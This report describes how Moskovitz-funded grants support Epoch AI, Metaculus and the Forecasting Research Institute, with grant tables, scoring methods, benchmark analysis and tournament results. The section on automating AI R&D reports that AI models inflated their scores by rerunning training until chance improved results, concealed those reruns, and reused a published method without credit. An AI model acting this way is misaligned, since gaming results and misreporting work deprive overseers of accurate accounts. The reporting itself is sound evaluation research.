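# Dustin Moskovitz's Funding of AI Forecasting and Evidence Organizations

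## How the money reaches forecasting and measurement groups, and why it was given

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna have paid for much of the research that measures and forecasts the progress of artificial intelligence. They have three main grantees in this area. Epoch AI tracks trends such as the computing power used to train new AI models and the models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing them. Metaculus runs a website where people post probabilities for future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, studies forecasting methods and collects forecasts from experts and experienced amateur forecasters. All three work on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

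Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of a separate organization, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The couple have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes.

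### From a first conversation to a payment

Good Ventures has no full-time staff. It reports that in 2023 it paid $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation. The grants Open Philanthropy recommended were therefore about 99% of the total.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual route to a grant. A staff investigator spots a promising group, talks to it and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation follows that takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the group wants to do, why it would matter and how it would use grants of different sizes. The investigator then sends a fuller case to their manager and the senior leadership, who usually decide within two weeks.

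The recommendation then goes to the funder, which may be Good Ventures or another partner. The funder runs its own legal checks and makes the formal decision. It can refuse, but more than 99.5% of the grants that reached this point have been funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee withdrew or postponed. In 2024, American nonprofits other than universities waited a median of 22 days for the money. Most grantees don't have to write a formal report. The investigator checks in with them, commonly every six months, and reviews the work again if a renewal comes up.

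In practice, then, the advisers' staff make the decision. The 99.5% figure leaves out every project that staff chose not to put forward, so it can't show how much the donors' preferences affect which projects staff recommend. The donors also have some role on the advisory side. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, from October 2025, Moskovitz describes himself as Open Philanthropy's chair. Tuna had a part in an older rule on how much freedom program officers had. As Open Philanthropy explained it, up to 40% of an officer's portfolio could consist of grants that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the organization's leader, did not find persuasive but might back if they knew more. Another 10% could skip even that test, subject to some basic checks.

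Other donors now use the same advisers. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) turned its program areas into funds that any large donor can join. Money from donors other than Good Ventures passed $100 million in 2024 and had more than doubled by November 2025. Chief executive Alexander Berger (2026) reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the total for 2025 was over $1 billion, the most in the organization's history, which puts the outside share at something like a fifth. The couple's fortune still accounts for most of the $7 billion given so far, according to Ben Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Smith wrote that the organization was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, and he expected it to handle much of the giving that would follow stock-market listings by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. A recent grant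 recommended by Coefficient Giving may therefore not be Moskovitz's money, so the payer needs to be checked for each grant.

### The stated reasons

Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, which also managed forecasting grants before forecasting had its own team. In late 2024 he wrote that his colleagues were very unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were the most worrying, when the worst of them might arrive and what would reduce them. These dangers included humans losing control of AI systems and a few people using such systems to concentrate power. He said this uncertainty was why most of the funding in the field had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, with Epoch AI as an example, rather than to advocacy for particular measures.

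This is an argument about the value of information. A donor who doesn't know which policy is right may do more good by finding out than by advocating a guess. The argument holds only if the findings arrive before decisions are made and would lead someone with power to act differently. A donor who was sure that the danger was close and that a particular remedy would work should fund the remedy instead.

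Some years earlier, Muehlhauser had looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little evidence (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. Groups that write exact questions with exact dates can spare later researchers that problem, although forecasts this long-range still take at least ten years to check.

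Benjamin Tereick, who joined in August 2023 to lead the work, made the case for treating forecasting as a separate field. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) gave the main goal as better high-stakes decisions. Tereick wanted to fund efforts to get decision-makers to use forecasts, and accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change their decisions. Tereick wrote that the team did not yet know which type of project was the most promising, and that Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute had already received grants. The new program therefore formalized funding that had begun several years earlier.

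Officials already employ analysts, but Coefficient Giving wrote on the program's page that decisions in national security and public health often rest on intuition or vague judgments about the future. "Probably" can mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. A stated probability removes that ambiguity. It also lets people check afterwards whose predictions deserve trust, which is the larger claim and depends on a method of scoring.

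### How to score a probability

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that something will happen, such as 70%, instead of a yes or no. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Judging accuracy fairly requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

The Brier score, the most important scoring rule here, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

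Squaring the gap rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *p* but announces *q*. The score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21. If the same person says 90%, the expected score is 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. Statisticians call a rule that favors honest forecasts in this way a proper scoring rule.

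A good score reflects both calibration, which means that things forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and resolution, which means telling apart the cases that will happen from those that won't. A weather forecaster who gives the city's yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Researchers often gather forecasts in a tournament, where many people answer the same questions and the organizers score or compare the answers. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier competitions. Organizers can't score a forecast about the distant future until the date arrives, which is a particular problem for AI timelines.

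### The funder's forecasts about its own grants

In early 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff began recording numerical forecasts of events that affected their own decisions, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. An investigator writing up a grant could add predictions with a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in two more European countries by January 2018, or an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

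Javier Prieto published the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false, with 382 true and 361 false. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.217. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's earlier forecasting tournament, scored 0.21.

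The grantmakers' forecasts scored modestly better than assigning 50% to every question would have, and nearly all of their weakness was in resolution. Prieto put resolution at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25 for questions this evenly split. That shortfall of 0.213 accounts for all but about 0.004 of their overall score, and the remainder reflects calibration errors. Prieto relayed Muehlhauser's explanation that people can learn calibration by reflecting on the limits of what they know, whereas resolution takes research into each question, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

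Staff looked badly overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure, since those events happened only slightly more than half the time. But they made only eight such predictions, compared with at least 40 in every other confidence band, so this is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

The results also call for caution because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Staff had not yet scored many overdue predictions, and those were not a random sample. Some questions, such as whether the funder would want to renew a grant, depended partly on the funder's own later choices. Accuracy did not fall for longer-range predictions, but Prieto suspected that investigators had avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. About three quarters of the predictions covered periods of less than three years, and the examples Prieto gave were mostly about what grantees would get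 done. The exercise shows that the funder was willing to publish mediocre results, but it is weak evidence on whether anybody can forecast the arrival of powerful AI.

### What Moskovitz has said

Moskovitz has talked publicly about AI timelines, but no known statement of his discusses Epoch AI, Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute, or explains why Good Ventures funds forecasting. The reasons given above come from his advisers.

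His remarks on timing fit with theirs. In August 2023, Moskovitz told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*) that extremely powerful AI might come the following year or might take ten years. He argued that either date could leave too little time for work on safety, because humanity usually has many decades to solve very hard problems. In October 2025 he told Stratechery that he was "pretty much a short timelines person". He softened this later in the conversation, saying that he did not know what would happen, but that his range of dates included short ones, which was enough to justify acting.

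He also said that around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, he had dismissed such systems as parrots that could not do math and would never scale. He later went back to those statements and found that he had been "totally wrong", which he described as part of what led him to worry about AI safety. He was doing informally what Prieto's colleagues did with a database, which was to make checkable claims and then check them.

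Moskovitz's AI timelines affect which policies he thinks are worthwhile. He said that Open Philanthropy had played a part in the debate over export controls on AI chips, and that he expected the controls to matter because his timelines were short. In the same interview, he said he had disagreed with the organization's program officers at times but had been too busy running Asana to pursue those disagreements, so a staff member's reasons are not necessarily his.

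### The Forecasting Fund, 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official focus area in January 2024. The two-person team, Tereick and Prieto, made grants and ran the organization's internal predictions. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, the program became the Forecasting Fund.

The December 2025 *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* (Klemin 2025) listed among the past month's news a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* planned $8–10 million in grants, with typical awards between $100,000 and $1 million. The team wanted systems that could answer forecasting questions, write out their reasoning or break a vague question into measurable parts. It expected AI forecasters to match or beat the top superforecasters soon, which would make forecasts far cheaper to produce. It was also interested in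 work on whether AI models reason truthfully and can identify their own limits. The team had considered the concern that such work would speed up AI itself, but judged the sums too modest, and the tools too far from basic model development, for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

The deadline was February 6, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down. It would still evaluate the proposals it had already received but expected to pay for fewer of them than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

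The organization has not publicly explained the closure. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, since the announcement followed a record year and total giving was still growing fast. The organization's priorities may have changed, or it may have decided that forecasting grants should be judged against other work on AI, but both explanations are guesses.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 essay by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting and found no clear case in which it had improved a decision. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed important decisions, many of which had to stay confidential. The essay's author was not speaking for Coefficient Giving, and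 no public evidence links the argument to the closure.

A forecasting project that applies to Navigating Transformative AI now presumably has to look better than other ways of spending that fund's money on AI. Forecasting projects partly avoided that comparison when they had a dedicated budget.

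## Epoch AI: measuring the pace of AI progress

Epoch AI remained funded after the Forecasting Fund closed, and received its largest grant in October 2026. Open Philanthropy's early grants to Epoch came from its program on risks from advanced AI. Epoch makes some forecasts, but most of its work is measurement.

### The grants

Epoch AI publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. Nine of them came through Coefficient Giving.

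| Date given by Epoch | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" about AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 (Good Ventures: February 2025) | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
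| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Coefficient Giving's donations total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch discloses an amount. The next-largest donors are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $646,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with $600,000. Epoch also earns money from contracts but doesn't publish the sums, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower than 96% by an unknown amount. About 92% of the $47.8 million was general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit.

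Open Philanthropy's own pages confirm five of the nine sums. The first appears in *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. The pages also list the $6.9 million grant, $188,558 for "worldview investigations", and $70,000 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The fifth is the $4.1 million grant, which Good Ventures and Epoch AI date differently. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025 and a term of two years. An older version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* already listed the grant under April 2024 and did not yet include the $8.5 million grant. Epoch's date fits a pattern of general support each spring or early summer. If the funder's date is right, Epoch received a two-year grant and then another twice the size two months later, which would be odd enough to raise the possibility that the $8.5 million includes the $4.1 million. Epoch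 lists them as separate grants, which is the more natural reading, but the public records don't settle it. If they overlap, the total falls to $43.7 million and the share of listed donations is still about 95%.

The other four sums, nearly three quarters of the total, come from Epoch's list. The list names Coefficient Giving rather than the donor behind each grant, so some of the 2026 money may have come from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

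### Counting the world's AI chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch estimates the number from their accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, which totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and assumes that 95–99% of it came from hardware. It then divides the revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors about which products are selling. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by an estimated price drawn from press reports and analysts.

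The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the widely used H100. That revenue corresponds to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The Hopper comparison is a weaker test of the model, because Epoch had raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly to account for Huang's figures. The Blackwell error is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy, and 15% is small for a quantity that more than doubles every year.

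Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second compared with an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. When Epoch launched the database, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, not counting the overhead of servers and buildings.

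Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, for which it has less evidence. It counts chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before anyone switches them on, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

Epoch has published two growth rates that are easy to confuse. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the total stock of computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, measured the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold, growth in the total stock must eventually slow to the same rate. It seems to be slowing already, since a November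 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. The same entry put growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold. That capacity also depends on how efficiently chips run agents, which counting operations doesn't measure.

People also use these estimates in arguments about export controls. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

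### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Chips are an input to AI progress, and the output is harder to measure. The best models soon get nearly everything right on any given benchmark, and researchers move on to a harder one, so an old model and a new one may have no useful test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by linking the benchmarks statistically. Three of the five authors were from Epoch and two were from Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

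They assumed that the score of an AI model on a benchmark follows

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The team found the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

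On this scale, GPT-4 as released in March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score about 3% and GPT-5 about 65%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 62 on the harder benchmark, so raw scores are a poor measure of the pace of progress.

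A single number leaves out a good deal about a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found signs of a speed-up around April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. However, when they tested their detection method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. Separate research on the length of tasks that AI can complete found a similar speed-up, which makes the result more believable, but this method alone couldn't establish it.

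The paper's most striking number is its estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. For this the team used a second equation,

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is the benefit of using more of them, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Meta trained several sizes of its Llama models by the same recipe, so differences within a family show the effect of *F* alone. Three Llama families gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore cut the computing by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year without losing capability.

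If that is right, a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing will soon fail to cover models as capable as those it was written for. But the estimate is shaky. The value of *k* comes from twelve models made by one company, and because *k* is in an exponent, small changes in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly gain of 4 times, and Llama 3.1 gives 20 times. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress in efficiency.

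Epoch now uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a different scale. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. The rate was 6 points a year for models without that ability. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

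### Testing whether AI can do AI research

Many arguments for short AI timelines assume that AI systems will take over AI research and so speed up their own development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to test this directly. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to improve a language model after its main training. The standard to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

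Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their records show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

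Epoch then tried newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without saying so, but still fell short of the original result. So the difficulty is partly in coming up with the idea and partly in carrying it out, which the models struggled to do even when they already had the idea.

The test covers one invention in one area of the field, so it can't show how often AI would succeed at research in general. Owen and Bye also wrote that progress had been exceptionally fast and that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, emphasized that trend more in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also found that these abilities are getting harder to measure.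 The findings are compatible because a low score in October 2026 doesn't show how long scores will stay low.

Epoch got a more favorable result for AI when it tested models on its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%.

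Epoch would probably not have announced that AI was "far from automating AI R&D" if it only wanted to please a donor worried about short timelines. But this is one publication among many, and Epoch's choice of what to study could still favor one view.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The most serious complaint about Epoch's independence concerned money from OpenAI. Epoch released its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It had paid mathematicians to write original problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that AI developers could not train on the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it, which many of the mathematicians had not known.

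In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 questions held back for testing. Epoch AI admitted that it had been wrong to disclose the funding only to contributors who asked about it. It acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

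The 50 held-back questions offer some protection, because a model that had memorized the others should do noticeably worse on these. But with only 50 questions, a model that solves 25% of such problems on average could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% by chance, so only a large amount of cheating would stand out. OpenAI's access to the problems is not evidence that it trained on them, but outsiders had no good way to rule that out.

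FrontierMath is also one of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an inflated score would raise a model's place there too, though only slightly because the index includes so many other benchmarks. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and disclose funding without being asked. Some data publishers now disclose the funding too. Our World in Data, for example, tells readers of its FrontierMath chart that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

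### The departure to Mechanize

In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI developers can train and test their systems. Some people in the AI safety movement were angry. They argued that donors had supported Epoch to help the world prepare for dangerous AI, and that the expertise built with that money was now helping to bring such AI closer.

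Mechanize's founders replied that full automation would make people enormously richer. When Epoch launched in 2022, its defenders had answered a similar worry by arguing that AI companies already had huge incentives to build larger models and that the public needed good information about them. Epoch AI now describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good. It concedes that many of its projects may help advance AI, but says it chooses them to improve public understanding.

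The reply about incentives is more convincing for Epoch's publications than for its staff. An AI company learns little from an outside estimate of how many chips it owns, but skill in designing hard, automatically graded tasks is useful for both measuring AI models and training them. Nobody has shown how much Mechanize gained from work that the safety grants paid for. The funder kept supporting Epoch when those employees left, and Epoch's list includes the $8.5 million in the same month and much more the following year.

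### What Epoch discloses about its paid work

Epoch AI now names its larger clients and gives the year and subject of each project, though it may leave out work worth less than $30,000. Google DeepMind has paid for a joint report, model evaluations and a test of its AI mathematics assistant on FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark. In 2026, it also paid for an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking answers to a newer set of unsolved problems. Epoch also evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

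When considering a contract, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It says it aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donations don't subsidize its clients, and it puts any profit into its public research. It also owns shares in AI and chip companies as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work becomes more important. This gives it a financial interest in the industry it measures. Epoch doesn't disclose the size of those holdings or what each client paid, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on the companies whose models it tests.

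## Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute: collecting and testing forecasts

Epoch's charts show what AI systems have done so far. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collect judgments from people, and increasingly from AI models, about whether the trends will continue and what would follow if they did.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy listed five awards to Metaculus, which add up to $11.9 million. Its known awards to FRI come to $17.8 million.

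| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI forecasting tournament, July 2019 | $100,000 |
| Metaculus | Platform, May 2022 | $5,500,000 |
| Metaculus | Platform, April 2023 | $3,000,000 |
| Metaculus | Platform, April 2024 | $2,750,000 |
| Metaculus | Tournaments comparing AI models with people | $532,400 |
| FRI | Research on forecasting methods, December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
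| FRI | Prize for its 2022 tournament | $75,000 |
| FRI | General support, February 2025 | $10,080,000 |
| FRI | Panel of AI experts | $1,071,000 |
| FRI | Study of disagreement about AI risk | $150,000 |
| FRI | Benchmark of AI forecasting | $100,000 |
| FRI | Analysis of past forecasting competitions | $60,000 |

Nearly all of Metaculus's money was for its website. Good Ventures lists the largest grant, for $3 million, among its own. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022), the grant was meant to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better planning tools for work on extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens.

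More than half of FRI's total came in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) describes two grants over three years for work that includes estimating existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and finding early warning signs of them. The total leaves out an October 2021 payment for planning work by Philip Tetlock, which Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists without an amount.

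### How Metaculus turns many forecasts into one

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time. For a yes-or-no question, the site's main figure is the community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. To calculate it, Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast in place *i* a weight proportional to *e*^√*i*. The community prediction is the probability with half of the total weight on each side.

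With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 8,100 times as much as the oldest, and the latest dozen or so make up half the total weight. The combined forecast can therefore change after news before most users return to the question, but a few recent forecasters can have a lot of influence on it.

A median also limits the effect of extreme answers. If five equally weighted people say 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 90%, the median is 15%, while the average is 29%. Combining forecasts helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that most people share.

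### The 2022 tournament

FRI's best-known study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to FRI, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some covering the next few years and others the rest of the century.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and next in mixed teams, where each group could try to persuade the other. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts. FRI paid for accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations.

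FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. This encourages people to think about views they don't hold, but it measures how well they know the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

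Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reported the median forecasts below. A catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
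| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Metaculus users, answering a similar question about an AI catastrophe by 2100, stood between the two groups at about 4%.

Different AI timelines explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. The remaining disagreement was about what such AI would do. Skeptics pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in very remote places, and expected humans to defend themselves. More worried participants argued that AI could use means such as bioweapons and attacks on supply chains,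 and that it might need to succeed only once.

The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, probably because they saw work on AI as underfunded.

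### Why few people changed their minds

Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by forecasts about events decades away. In support of this, the researchers found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

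The format may be partly to blame. In comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants described largely anonymous teams, hastily written notes and waits of a week or more for a reply. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, which meant that many experts missed much of the debate.

The experts were also an unusual sample, so the 12% figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Only 30 experts gave the forecasts behind that figure. Across all subjects, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement.

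Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to wording. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, which is plausible because they had more practice with probabilities. But even a much weaker effect could exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

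Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, though that was only five people. Superforecasters outscored the experts, which may count in their favor, but their advantage came entirely from predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views.

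### What happened to the short-range forecasts

In September 2025, FRI scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
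| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying 50% every time. But the four results aren't independent. AI models generally improved faster than people expected, so one misjudgment could have produced all four errors.

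Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

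Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes, which favored the formulas. Even so, a decision-maker trying to predict next year's benchmark scores may do as well with a good chart from Epoch as with a panel of forecasters.

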